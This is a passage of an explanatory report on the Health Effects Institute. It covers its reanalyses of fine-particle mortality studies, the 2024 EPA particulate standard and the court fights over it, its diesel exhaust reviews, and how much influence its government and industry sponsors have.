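The estimate fell to 0.27 per cent with a stricter setting and to 0.21 per cent with a different statistical method. In a city with 50 deaths a day, the original figure means about one extra death for every five days on which PM10 is 10 µg/m³ higher, and the lowest figure means about one for every ten. The 0.21 per cent estimate was still 3.5 times its standard error, so chance was an unlikely explanation, but it was only about half the original estimate.

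The researchers made the problem public. Other teams had used the same software, so EPA needed to know how many other results were wrong. Those teams redid their analyses. HEI had a special panel review the new versions and published them together in 2003, which let anyone see how far each estimate had moved. HEI handled the mistake well, but its reviewers had passed the earlier NMMAPS work without noticing the fault. Independent reviewers can miss an error when they trust the same tool as the researchers. The fault did not affect the Six Cities or Cancer Society results, which came from a different kind of model.

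### Does cleaner air still do harm?

American air became much cleaner after these studies. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which 25 states filed at the Supreme Court in 2026, puts the national average for fine particles at 13.5 µg/m³ at the start of the century and 7.6 two decades later. EPA also lowered its annual limit, from 15 µg/m³ in 1997 to 12 in 2013. The people in the older studies had mostly breathed dirtier air than this, so those studies were a poor guide to the effects of lowering the limit further.

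If the reanalysed Cancer Society figure applies at every level of pollution, cutting fine particles from 12 to 9 µg/m³ would lower the death rate by about 2 per cent, but if there is a safe level above 12, the same cut would prevent no deaths. In 2000, Krewski's team examined the relationship between particle levels and death rates and found signs of both a straight line and a curve, depending on the method.

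HEI responded by choosing three teams, again by competition, to study people in places with little pollution. According to Greenbaum, the studies covered 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. All three teams found that death rates still rose with fine particles at levels below the legal limits of the time. The American team, which studied older people enrolled in Medicare, the public health insurance programme, estimated that cutting fine particles by 10 µg/m³ would reduce deaths by 6 to 7 per cent. That is close to the Cancer Society figure, although the Medicare study looked at a different population breathing cleaner air.

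Such large numbers make chance an implausible explanation, but they do not remove bias. Medicare's records do not show who smokes, and many of the European records have the same gap, so the researchers had to allow for smoking indirectly. In Canada the association with fine particles weakened when the researchers took ozone into account, much as it had in 2000 when Krewski's team added sulphur dioxide. The teams also had to estimate pollution at people's homes with computer models, because monitors are scarce in the cleanest places. An error of 1 µg/m³ matters far more where the concentration is 5 µg/m³ than where it is 25.

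### The objectors who still wanted the data

Some critics never accepted the findings. In 2017, an epidemiologist with a long career at the University of California, Los Angeles, published his own reanalysis of the Cancer Society data. He concluded that fine particles do not cause premature deaths in the United States, and accused Pope and his colleagues of serious errors in the 1995 paper. Krewski's team had reached a different conclusion, and its work is the stronger evidence because it included an audit and a much wider set of tests, under a panel that included sceptics.

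In April 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, EPA itself revived the old demand for the data. It proposed a "transparency" rule that would have kept the agency from relying on important studies unless the underlying data were publicly available for others to check. Supporters said that people who must obey a rule should be able to test the science behind it. Opponents replied that the rule would exclude many of the best studies of human health because they rest on confidential records.

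HEI's reanalysis had avoided that choice by letting outsiders see everything and publish their findings without releasing anybody's records. This never satisfied people who wanted to run the numbers themselves or who did not trust HEI to pick the outsiders. EPA issued a softer final version of the rule in January 2021, telling its officials to give more weight to studies with available data. A federal court in Montana threw it out within a month, at the new administration's request, because of how EPA had adopted it. The court therefore did not decide whether a reanalysis like HEI's is an adequate substitute for public data.

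### From 12 to 9 micrograms

At the end of 2020, EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts required by the Clean Air Act, was still divided over whether to keep the annual fine-particle limit of 12 µg/m³. EPA kept it. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air standards, wrote that members who favoured keeping the limit thought "substantial uncertainty" remained about the link between fine particles and death. Other members pointed to studies that still found an association when researchers excluded exposures above 12 µg/m³.

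Under President Biden, EPA reopened the question, and this time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most of its members were new, so the unanimity may partly reflect who was on it. But two members had served both times, and one of them had favoured 12 before deciding that the newer evidence showed it was inadequate. That member's change of mind is better evidence of the studies' influence than the votes of new appointees.

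The committee still disagreed about where to set the standard. A majority recommended a level between 8 and 10 µg/m³, and a minority recommended between 10 and 11. In March 2024 EPA chose 9.

The two administrations reached different limits partly because they read the studies differently. In 2020 the EPA Administrator averaged the mean pollution levels from a group of American studies and got 13.5 µg/m³. This was above the existing limit, so it seemed to support keeping that limit. His successor set the limit just below 9.3 µg/m³, the lowest average at which a key American study had found harm. He also gave weight to studies that estimate exposure by combining monitor readings with computer models, as HEI's American low-pollution team had done. Better data can narrow such a disagreement, but someone still has to decide how cautious the limit should be.

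### The standard in court

Industry groups and a coalition of states sued. Trump's return to office then brought EPA, HEI's government sponsor, onto the same side as the industries it regulates. In November 2025 the agency asked the court to strike down its own standard, arguing that it had exceeded its legal powers and had been wrong to ignore costs.

On 26 June 2026 the court rejected all the challenges and EPA's request. As Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* points out, EPA had been trying to remove the standard without the formal process for changing a rule, which would have required it to justify the change with evidence.

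The D.C. Circuit found little to decide on the science. The challengers argued that EPA's evidence pointed to a limit of 10 rather than 9. They did not claim that the agency had overlooked an important study or a key health factor, and they gave no meaningful evidence that it had misused the studies it had. In 1997 opponents had questioned whether the link between fine particles and death was real at all, so the scientific dispute had narrowed a great deal, at least in court.

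The ruling does not establish that 9 µg/m³ is the correct limit, because judges defer to EPA's scientific judgement if the agency has explained it reasonably. The court said that other limits could have been permissible on the same record. It also confirmed that EPA may not consider costs when it sets these standards, so opponents who think a limit is too expensive have a reason to attack the science or the procedure instead.

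Supporting HEI did not stop industry groups from challenging the standard. The American Petroleum Institute and the American Chemistry Council both joined the case, and HEI's 2025 annual report lists both as supporters, the Chemistry Council as a funder of its student fellowships. They could argue that EPA had broken the law without rejecting HEI's findings. No car maker or car makers' association sued, although the national business groups that did may well have car makers as members. The car industry also had less at stake. Daly (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*, describes the standard as a limit on pollution from coal-fired power plants, factories and other industrial sources.

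The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, other business organisations and 25 states have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, as the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) announced in August. The states' petition raises two legal questions: whether EPA can revise a standard early without a full review of the science, and whether the law bars it from considering costs and feasibility when deciding whether to do so. The states also argue that the evidence of harm becomes less certain as the limit gets lower, but they do not ask the Court to rule on that scientific argument. In October several free-market groups, including the Heartland Institute, filed a brief in support, according to *CFACT joins allies in urging Supreme Court to hear challenge* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of mainstream climate science.

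The standard remains in force in the meantime, but it has had little effect so far. EPA must first decide which areas fail to meet it, and the states must then write plans to clean them up. In July 2026 a federal court in California ordered EPA to finish identifying those areas by 6 February 2027.

### Lives saved, without a price

EPA has meanwhile changed how it uses this research in other rules. In a January 2026 rule on combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate electricity, the agency dropped its longstanding practice of putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency will count only the costs to industry. Mary Rice, a lung specialist at Harvard, said she was worried about the effect on health.

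The change does not alter the legal test for the national standards, because EPA may not consider costs in setting them. It matters for rules on particular sources of pollution, where officials have long compared the cost of a control with the savings. To estimate the savings, analysts take a relative risk from studies like the ones HEI checked, calculate how many deaths a cut in fine particles would prevent, and multiply by a dollar value for each death. Without that last step, two rules that cost industry the same look equally worthwhile in the comparison, even if one prevents a thousand deaths and the other prevents none.

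## What did HEI conclude about diesel exhaust, and who accepted it?

To count the deaths a rule would prevent, analysts need a quantitative risk assessment, an estimate of how much illness a given level of exposure causes. Over two decades, HEI examined whether a reliable one could be made for diesel exhaust and lung cancer. In 1995 its experts thought the data inadequate. In 1999 they rejected the main data set and said that another might become useful. In 2015 a new panel concluded that two later studies were good enough to use in such an assessment. EPA accepted HEI's early caution, but California did not. An adviser to the mining industry attacked the 2015 conclusion.

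### The missing measurements

Diesel engines emit more soot than petrol engines, and hundreds of chemicals cling to the soot particles, including some known or suspected to cause cancer. *Diesel Exhaust* (Nauss, 1997) summarised HEI's 1995 review, which covered more than 30 studies of people who worked around diesel engines. Their risk of lung cancer was 1.2 to 1.5 times that of other workers. Smoking did not seem to explain the whole difference, because most studies that allowed for it still found one. But nobody had measured how much exhaust the workers breathed in the years that mattered for their cancers, and most researchers had relied on work histories instead.

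Those histories can show that a job is dangerous, but not how much risk a given amount of exhaust adds. Suppose that railway workers get lung cancer 1.4 times as often as other people, and that the risk rises in a straight line with exposure. If they breathed 50 µg/m³ of diesel soot, each microgram per cubic metre adds 0.8 per cent to the risk, so city air containing 2 µg/m³ adds 1.6 per cent. If they breathed 500 µg/m³, the same city air adds only 0.16 per cent, a tenth as much, even though the workers' cancer rate is the same.

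Experiments on rats gave exact doses, but their results might not apply to people. Rats developed lung tumours after breathing 2,000 to 10,000 µg/m³ of diesel particles for most of their lives, but hamsters did not, and the results in mice were unclear. Rats that breathed carbon black, which is similar soot without the attached chemicals, developed tumours at about the same rate. The amount of dust had probably overwhelmed the rats' ability to clear their lungs. City air contained about a thousandth as much diesel soot, so HEI's working group doubted that the same thing would happen to people breathing it.

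### One set of railway records, two answers

In 1994 EPA and California's environmental agency each published a draft assessment of diesel exhaust. Both agencies had analysed the same records of American railway workers. EPA's staff, working with the risk analyst Kenny Crump, found that lung cancer did not increase with exposure, so EPA based its estimate on data from rats. California's staff found that it did increase, and based their estimate on the workers. In 1996 HEI, the two agencies and others held a workshop to find out why the findings differed, but they could not explain the difference.

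HEI then appointed seven experts, two of them from its own Research and Review Committees, who produced *Diesel Emissions and Lung Cancer* (1999). HEI asked them whether the existing studies of workers could support a quantitative risk assessment, not whether diesel exhaust causes cancer, a question on which other bodies had already taken positions. Only two groups of workers, on the railways and in trucking, had any exposure measurements to go with their health records.

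The railway study included 55,407 workers and 1,694 lung cancers. The panel found that train crews had a higher risk than clerks, as one would expect if exhaust were the cause. But within each type of job, the people who had worked longest had the lowest risk. An analyst would conclude that exhaust was harmful by comparing jobs, but could conclude the opposite by comparing years of work.

A long career may look protective because people in poor health tend to leave a job early, a bias that epidemiologists call the healthy worker survivor effect. Smoking, or lung cancers missing from the records, could also have distorted the pattern. The panel could not separate these explanations because nobody had measured exposure during the years the study covered. With a longer follow-up, Garshick, Laden and colleagues (2004) counted 4,351 lung cancer deaths among 54,973 railway workers in *Lung Cancer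 in Railroad Workers Exposed to Diesel Exhaust*, but more deaths could not do much to make up for the missing exposure measurements.

The panel advised against using the railway data to estimate the risk from ordinary outdoor air. It was more hopeful about the trucking data, which covered 996 lung cancer deaths among Teamsters union members. Truckers' exposures were closer to the public's, and the researchers had used a better marker of diesel soot. But they had guessed when trucking companies switched to diesel, and drivers' exposure was hard to separate from background pollution. The panel said the data "may be useful" after further scrutiny, which it wanted done quickly.

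The report's outside reviewers included Crump and Stanley Dawson, who later co-wrote a published risk estimate from the railway data that reached the opposite conclusion to Crump's. EPA and California still disagreed. DieselNet's *Revised draft assessment of possible diesel health hazards* describes EPA's 1999 draft as agreeing with HEI and contradicting California. EPA's final assessment also gave no figure for the cancer risk, according to DieselNet's *EPA Health Assessment Document for Diesel Exhaust approved by the CASAC panel*. California kept its figure and used it to support early and strict limits on diesel emissions.

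### Measuring soot in trucks and mines

HEI did some of the groundwork for better research. It paid for six feasibility studies of possible groups of workers and ways to measure their exposure, including one on the American trucking industry, which it published in *Research Directions to Improve Estimates of Human Exposure and Risk* (2002). Two large studies with much more detailed exposure estimates appeared in 2012.

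Garshick, Laden and colleagues (2012), in *Lung Cancer and Elemental Carbon Exposure in Trucking Industry Workers*, followed 31,135 men who had worked for four unionised companies. Between 2001 and 2006 the team took more than 4,000 measurements of elemental carbon, the black carbon in soot, at truck terminals and in cabs. It estimated levels back to 1971 from old records of haze in city air, and checked the method against a survey from 1988 and 1989.

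Among truckers, as among railway workers, those with long careers had a lower risk of lung cancer. After the team adjusted for length of service, the risk rose by about 7 per cent for each 1,000 µg/m³-months of exposure, roughly equivalent to ten years at 8 µg/m³. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 1 per cent fall to a 15 per cent rise, so chance could explain the trend. The difference between the most and least exposed men was clearer, but only after the team excluded mechanics, whose work had changed too much for recent measurements to indicate their past exposure.

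The Diesel Exhaust in Miners Study covered people who had breathed far more exhaust. Two federal bodies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, studied 12,315 workers at eight mines producing potash, salt, limestone or trona, a mineral used to make soda ash. They chose mines thought to contain little radon, silica or asbestos, which also cause lung cancer.

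| | Trucking study | Miners study |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 31,135 men | 12,315 men |
| Follow-up of deaths | 1985 to 2000 | From each mine's first use of diesel, as early as 1947, to 1997 |
| Lung cancers | 779 | About 200 |
| Main soot measurements | 2001 to 2006 | 1998 to 2001 |
| Basis for earlier exposures | Haze records and an older survey | Carbon monoxide readings, engine power and mine ventilation |
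| Relative risk, most exposed quarter against least | 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.10), without mechanics | About 2.8 (1.28 to 6.26) |
| Smoking | No individual adjustment | Adjusted, using interviews |

The miners' figure comes from comparing 198 men who died of lung cancer with 562 similar men who had not. The researchers asked relatives about smoking, which was a far stronger cause of cancer than diesel. Current smokers of two or more packs a day had about 12 times the risk of men who had never smoked. The most exposed quarter of miners had accumulated at least three times the soot needed to place a trucker in the top quarter of the truckers' study, so a larger effect among miners is not surprising.

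### The industry and the miners study

In 1999 HEI expected results from the miners study in about 2003. In *The Little Engine That Could*, Frank Mirer, a public health professor, blames the long delay on lawsuits by mine management and intervention by Congress. Mirer had dealt with diesel exhaust on the union side, so he is not a neutral observer, but his criticism is not aimed at HEI, which did not run the study.

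In June 2012 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) moved diesel exhaust from "probably carcinogenic" to its top category, "carcinogenic to humans". The miners study was the main new evidence. IARC's categories reflect how sure scientists are that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes at a given dose. The 2012 classification therefore did not contradict HEI's doubts in 1999 about calculating the risk.

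The federal researchers let outside teams use the data. A coalition organised by the Engine Manufacturers Association paid for several reanalyses, whose authors included Crump and Suresh Moolgavkar, one of the sceptics on HEI's earlier panel on fine particles. The reanalyses reproduced the original results and then changed the assumptions.

Crump, Van Landingham and colleagues (2015), in *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer*, tried nine estimates of the miners' exposure. Eight still showed a link with lung cancer before the team adjusted for radon. After that adjustment, the six new estimates showed no effect in men who had worked only underground. When the team stopped using carbon monoxide to estimate soot in a 2016 paper, the upward trend shrank to a fifth of its original size, or a twelfth after adjusting for radon, and was no longer statistically significant.

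The objection to carbon monoxide has merit, because about half the old readings were too low for the instruments to detect and the original researchers had to fill in values statistically. But engine power and ventilation records are also indirect evidence of what a miner breathed. Random errors in exposure estimates usually make a real effect look smaller, so the weaker trend does not show that the new estimates are better. The case for a radon effect is not strong either. The original researchers had found signs of one at a single mine, but these disappeared when they excluded older men employed before 1947.

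Some critics had no obvious link to industry. Matthias Möhner, for example, worked for Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. In *The Diesel Exhaust in Miners Study provides no evidence for an increase* (2018), he argued that a miner's year of birth was related both to his exposure and to his chance of having smoked. Information about a man's smoking also sometimes came from relatives, up to 50 years after his death. Möhner's criticism deserves an answer regardless of who else found it useful.

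### The 2015 panel

HEI began to reconsider its 1999 conclusion in November 2012, at the request of its government and industry sponsors, according to DieselNet's *HEI to launch new diesel epidemiology project*. By then, engine makers helped to fund HEI, and their association also organised the funding for the reanalyses that HEI's panel would have to judge.

The panel had nine members under Daniel Krewski, who had led the reanalysis of the fine-particle studies. Demers was a member, as were Charles Poole, who had served on the 1999 panel, and Susan Woskie, who had helped to measure the railway workers' exposure in the 1980s. The panel checked the new studies against the research needs that HEI had listed in 1999, read the published criticisms and ran its own analyses of the miners' data.

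*Diesel Update* (Greenbaum, 2016) reported that the panel found both studies well designed and useful for quantitative risk assessment of older diesel engines. Neither study had perfect exposure records, but both measured a good marker of diesel soot in the industry concerned and used a documented method to estimate past levels. The 1999 panel had asked for this kind of improvement.

The panel also set conditions for estimating the risk. Analysts should work out how much, and in which direction, errors in the exposure figures could change the result. They should also try several mathematical models, including different assumptions about how long after exposure a cancer appears. Greenbaum added in his slides that they should test every alternative model as severely as the original ones, which applies equally to the industry's reanalyses. The workers had breathed exhaust from engines built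 before 2000, so the results could not be assumed to apply to new engines.

EPA's *HEI report on exposure to diesel exhaust* (2015) relayed the conclusion without objection. Roger McClellan, the mining industry's adviser on the subject, rejected it in *Critique of Health Effects Institute Special Report 19* (2016). He argued that even a qualified endorsement ignored the uncertainty in the exposure estimates. He also complained that no panel member had experience of diesel equipment underground and that the panel had declined an invitation to visit one of the mines. McClellan called the industry-funded analysts "independent", though he co-wrote one of their papers.

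A mine visit might have helped the panel judge the ventilation estimates, and it is hard to see why the members refused. But the panel did include David Foster, an expert on diesel engines, and McClellan himself says that Foster largely wrote an appendix suggesting an approach like the one the industry's analysts later used. McClellan also concedes that the original miners analysis contains a clear, statistically significant sign that diesel exhaust raises the risk of lung cancer at some exposures. He and the panel disagreed mainly about whether the data could show how much the risk rises.

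### Newer engines, cleaner exhaust

During the scientific debate over old diesel engines, HEI was also testing new ones in the Advanced Collaborative Emissions Study (ACES), which examined whether their exhaust was less harmful as well as cleaner. EPA's limits for 2007 led manufacturers to fit heavy trucks with soot filters, and stricter limits on nitrogen oxides followed in 2010.

Engineers measured emissions from four engines that met the 2007 limits, then from three that met the 2010 limits. The engines emitted more than 99 per cent less particle mass than older ones, and more than 90 per cent less polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of chemicals that includes several known causes of cancer. Elemental carbon made up 16 per cent of the mass of the remaining soot in 2010, down from 70 per cent in 1998.

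In *Advanced Collaborative Emissions Study (ACES)*, McDonald, Doyle-Eisele and colleagues (2015) then exposed rats to exhaust from one of the 2007 engines, chosen at random. They used twice as many rats as a standard government cancer test and exposed them for 80 hours a week for up to 30 months. The exhaust caused no lung tumours, but the rats did have mild inflammation, probably caused by nitrogen dioxide, which the 2010 engines emit less of.

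Both government and industry had reasons to hope for this result. Engine makers, who help fund HEI, wanted to sell the new engines. HEI's government sponsors included EPA and the Department of Energy, as Overdrive's *Study exhaust from newer diesel engines not linked to cancer* noted. The Department of Energy's slides on the project, *Advanced Collaborative Emissions Study (ACES)*, listed greater "public acceptance and use" of the engines among the project's expected benefits.

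Mirer argues that the rats breathed too little soot to test whether it causes cancer. The highest dose was about 5 µg/m³ of particles, while an older experiment had produced tumours at 3,500 µg/m³. The researchers set the doses by the level of nitrogen oxides and used a different, possibly more resistant strain of rat. In Mirer's view, the study "produced no information" about how toxic new diesel exhaust could be.

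He is right about the particles but overstates his point about the exhaust. According to McClellan, researchers in a typical 1980s experiment diluted exhaust about tenfold and still exposed rats to 7,000 µg/m³ of particles. ACES researchers diluted the new exhaust fiftyfold. Undiluted, the old exhaust would have contained about 70,000 µg/m³ and the new exhaust about 250. Even at the old tenfold dilution, the ACES rats would have breathed only 25 µg/m³. The dose was low mostly because the new exhaust was cleaner, which also benefits people near new trucks.

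HEI's 1995 review gives a better reason for caution. It suggested that rats get tumours because large amounts of dust overwhelm their lungs. Exposure to 5 µg/m³ would not do that, so the absence of tumours was predictable and is weak evidence about whether the chemicals in the exhaust could cause cancer in people by some other route. The ACES team also ran tests for genetic damage, which bear more directly on that question. The Health Effects Institute's *Executive Summary. The Advanced Collaborative Emissions Study (ACES)* (2015) reports no significant health effects of any kind.

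Greenbaum was less cautious when he presented the results publicly. Automotive Fleet's *Clean diesel exhaust safe for animal lungs and probably humans* reports that he said the results could be taken to mean people's lungs were not harmed either, because animal and human lungs work similarly. HEI had spent years warning regulators against drawing conclusions about people so readily from rats. A negative result in an unusually sensitive animal is some reassurance, but it doesn't justify such a broad claim.

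These findings do not show that older engines are safe. Greenbaum said, in remarks published by Autoblog (2015), that the results were a reason to replace them faster. In 2016 only about 40 per cent of American diesel trucks dated from 2007 or later, so most of the fleet still lacked the technology that ACES had tested. DieselNet pointed out that many new engines for construction machinery and other off-road uses also had no soot filter.

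Industry supporters used the ACES findings but rejected HEI's conclusions about the miners. MSHA's *Request for Information* (2017), a summary of comments sent to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, describes a submission that cited ACES to show the benefits of modern engines and called the 2015 panel's report flawed. HEI had produced both, so its reputation for neutrality was evidently not enough to make people accept a conclusion they disliked.

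### Did HEI move too slowly?

Critics who say that joint research delays regulation can point to 1999, when a report from HEI, which is partly funded by engine makers, helped justify EPA's decision not to quantify the cancer risk. Without an estimate, a manufacturer could more easily argue that a limit on diesel soot was not worth its cost. Mirer thinks the 30 or so earlier studies should have been enough to call diesel exhaust a known carcinogen, whatever the miners study found.

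The 1999 panel concluded that nobody could derive a reliable dose from data in which risk fell the longer people worked, but it did not deny that diesel exhaust was dangerous. That was a fair reading of the data, regardless of who paid for it. The panel also said that regulators had to make decisions despite the uncertainty. Mirer recounts that federal scientists published a risk estimate for miners in 1998 and that the mine safety agency used it in a 2001 standard. EPA later required much cleaner trucks without a numerical estimate of cancer risk.

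After 2012, HEI's panel took three years to decide that the new studies were usable. Meanwhile, six epidemiologists, including some who had produced the evidence under review, used them in *Exposure-Response Estimates for Diesel Engine Exhaust and Lung Cancer Mortality*, which combined the miners study with two studies of truckers. Mirer reports their estimate that 1 µg/m³ of elemental carbon at work causes 1.7 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, and that diesel exhaust accounts for about 6 per cent of American lung cancer deaths. HEI's panel gave no estimate. Its slower review was worth having because people who had not run the studies needed to check them, but a regulator who waited for it lost time.

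HEI has since made the replacement of older fleets a main subject of research in its plan for 2025 to 2030. It also has a Panel on Heavy Duty Diesel Fleet Turnover, acknowledged in its 2025 annual report. A recent HEI study on a small part of this subject found that pupils' attendance and educational achievement improved when school districts replaced old diesel buses.

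## How much power do HEI's sponsors keep?

HEI's sponsors keep considerable power over which questions it studies and how much research it can afford, but much less over what the studies find. They approve the directors, advise on the five-year plan and decide whether to keep funding it. A company facing an expensive rule may also gain simply from the time that research takes. HEI has answered each of these concerns, some more convincingly than others.

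### Approving the board

The directors appoint both scientific committees and approve the studies, so a sponsor that could pick the directors would need little other influence. At Rutgers University in December 1999, Terry Keating, then at EPA, said that sponsors approve appointments to the board, which then acts independently (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000, *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*).

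Keating credited the idea for HEI to Charles Powers, who was chief environmental officer of the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran EPA's office for vehicle pollution. They persuaded the heads of the big car companies to support the plan. Powers also co-wrote the workshop report, and Cummins still sponsors HEI, so this is a friendly account from people close to the institute.

Both EPA and the companies must approve each director. Suppose they consider ten candidates, from the most sympathetic to industry to the keenest on regulation. If EPA rejects the three at one end and the companies the three at the other, four remain in the middle. Neither side has much reason to distrust a board chosen this way. But the process also removes anyone who has criticised a sponsor loudly, including critics who were right. HEI replies that no director has ties to a sponsor and that sponsors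 take no part in the board's later decisions. That addresses pressure on sitting directors, but not how the sponsors choose them.

David Guston, who organised the workshop, called such bodies boundary organisations, meaning institutions that work between politics and science and answer to people on both sides, which he thought helped them stay neutral. His example was the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions under a board of Democrats and Republicans. Favouring either party would have been dangerous for the office because it had to satisfy both. HEI has to satisfy both a regulator and the companies that the regulator oversees, which ought to have a similar effect.

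A new Republican Congress abolished the office in 1995, mainly to show that it could cut spending. The office's neutrality had protected its reputation, but Congress still controlled all of its funding. HEI is safer in that respect because its two main sponsors have separate budgets.

Guston's theory also assumes that the two sides want different things. In 2025 EPA asked a court to strike down its own limit on fine particles, as industry groups wanted. If EPA and the industry sponsors want the same answer, neither has much reason to block a director who might give it to them. HEI would then have to rely on its committees, its publication rules and the directors already in place.

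### Choosing the questions

Official reviewers at first complained that HEI paid too little attention to its sponsors. In 1986 GAO praised HEI's research but wanted more of it to be relevant to EPA, which had rated at least 44 per cent of it as highly relevant. That rating is hard to interpret because EPA was a sponsor judging how useful the research was to itself. An institute could get a low rating either because it chose its agenda badly or because it insisted on asking its own questions.

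The National Academy of Sciences reached a similar verdict in 1993. By Keating's account, it found that HEI's research was of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. It advised HEI to write a strategic plan, improve relations with its sponsors, widen its research agenda and look for money outside the car industry. HEI then enlarged its board, began to study sources of pollution other than vehicles, found new sponsors and started reanalysing other researchers' data. HEI's best-known project, the reanalysis of the fine-particle studies, was therefore the kind of work the Academy's criticism had encouraged.

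These reforms also gave sponsors more chances to influence the agenda. Keating described a work cycle that begins when the Research Committee and staff ask sponsors what research they need. HEI also reviews and updates its five-year plan annually after consulting sponsors and other interested parties, according to a grant record published by EPA.

Sponsors can gain as much from influencing which questions HEI studies as from influencing the answers. *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, by Sheila Jasanoff, summarizes an argument from her book *The Fifth Branch* that no fixed boundary separates science from policy, and that people draw one in the course of giving advice. HEI draws it between choosing priorities, where sponsors have a say, and running studies, where they do not. But choosing priorities already involves policy. An engine maker would rather see HEI test the exhaust of its newest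 engine than count the illnesses caused by trucks it sold twenty years ago. The company would benefit if HEI did only the first study, even if the research were flawless.

In the case of diesel, HEI did both kinds of work. It is also open about its sponsors' role. Slides that HEI presented at the National Academies list "responding to the needs of HEI industry & government sponsors" among the purposes of its plan, along with the needs of other interested parties. HEI argues that research nobody can use will not improve regulation, and that the Research Committee makes the final choice of priorities. This defence is reasonable, and GAO and the Academy would presumably have agreed with it. Its weakness is that if a sponsor talked HEI out of a topic early on, outsiders would have no published study to check.

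### How equal are the halves?

HEI has long presented equal funding as a mark of its independence. In *Health Effects of Particulate Matter*, its vice president, Robert O'Keefe (2002), told a Senate committee that EPA and industry funded it "jointly and equally". Ten years later, in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, Greenbaum (2012) used the looser phrase "joint and balanced funding" before a House subcommittee.

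In 1999 government and industry were each paying about $3 million a year. Keating said the total had changed little since HEI's founding, largely because the original agreement had no provision for raising it. American consumer prices roughly doubled over HEI's first two decades, so the same money bought about half as much research, without either sponsor having to vote for a cut.

EPA's contribution later rose and then fell again.

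| Period of EPA's core grant | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | $18.75 million | $3.75 million |
| 2020 to 2025 | $25 million | $5 million |
| 2025 to 2030 | $15 million | $3 million |

The latest figure comes from HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award records. EPA could still add money before the grant ends in August 2030. As it stands, the award is 40 per cent smaller than the previous one. It returns EPA's yearly contribution to the amount Keating reported in 1999, although prices have nearly doubled again since then.

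EPA's grant does not require industry to contribute an equal amount. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Reported Outlays Under EPA Grant R828112-01* (2005), an audit of the 2000–2005 grant, noted that the grant had no matching requirement, though HEI told the auditors that car makers had contributed as much as the government. The record of the 2025 award also shows no required contribution from anyone else. Equal funding is therefore a custom that either side can abandon without breaking the terms of the grant. In 1993 the Academy advised HEI to be less strict about equal funding.

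Recent accounts from the Health Effects Institute show how far the actual payments can move from an even split.

| Income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Other income | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
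| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

Counting only the first two lines, EPA's share fell from 45 per cent to 30 per cent in a year. Timing may explain part of that fall. The old five-year grant was running out, and the new one did not begin until September 2025, two months after the accounts closed. EPA's share over the two years combined was 38 per cent, which is a steadier figure. If EPA now pays $3 million a year and industry continues at its recent level, EPA's share will be about 36 per cent.

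HEI's industry supporters also include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main American oil and gas trade association, and the accounts do not separate their money from the car makers'. The figures therefore cannot show that car makers alone pay more than EPA does. EPA contributes less than industry to one programme, but with the energy contracts included, it supplied 56 per cent of HEI's total income in the year to June 2025.

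### The threat to stop paying

A sponsor's greatest power over HEI is that it can stop funding it. HEI spent more than it took in for two years, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million in mid-2025. Donors had restricted the use of most of what remained. The unrestricted $2.1 million would cover about seven weeks of HEI's spending.

A single manufacturer could not do HEI much harm by withdrawing its funding. HEI lists 19 vehicle and engine manufacturers as research sponsors. Even if they supplied the whole industry contribution in equal parts, each would account for only about 2 per cent of HEI's income. EPA could do far more damage by withdrawing, and so could the manufacturers if they left together.

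The five-year cycle gives HEI some protection. Sponsors renew their support on the basis of a whole research plan, so a sponsor that disliked a single report would normally have to wait before acting on it. It would also have to explain its departure to the other side. But a sponsor can punish HEI without saying so, by renewing for a smaller amount and blaming its budget. Nothing in the 2025 award record indicates that EPA reduced the grant because of HEI's findings, but the reduction still leaves HEI with less money for research.

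The same record lists three of the Trump administration's policy goals for the award: clean air, land and water for every American, restoring "American energy dominance", and protecting and bringing back American car industry jobs. The more detailed aim under each goal is listed only as "TBD" (to be determined). The description of the work follows HEI's usual procedures, and HEI expects to fund 20 to 40 studies over the five years.

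The goals are probably labels that officials use to sort the agency's spending, and they give EPA no power to choose a study or edit a report. They could matter more at the next renewal, because an official who has to show what HEI has done for car industry jobs will have little use for a study that finds a new hazard in car exhaust. The award comes from EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the agency's air pollution rules and so has the most direct interest in the results.

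### The quarrel over the books

The 2005 audit is the most critical official document about HEI, but it concerned bookkeeping. By the end of 2003 HEI had charged $12,009,473 to the EPA grant. The auditors did not question the $10 million spent on research contracts, but they questioned all of the remaining $2,009,473, which covered pay, benefits, travel and other costs.

Federal rules required HEI to show how much of each employee's time went to government work. HEI's time sheets recorded activities such as "study review" but did not link them to the EPA grant. Instead, HEI selected six employees and charged their pay to EPA, whether or not they worked on the grant full time. One of them, the Director of Finance and Administration, told the auditors that she also did unrelated work.

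HEI replied that it ran a single programme funded jointly by EPA and industry, so everything its staff did served both. Because it charged each of them half of the total cost, HEI argued that the missing detail made no practical difference unless the auditors rejected more than half of the total.

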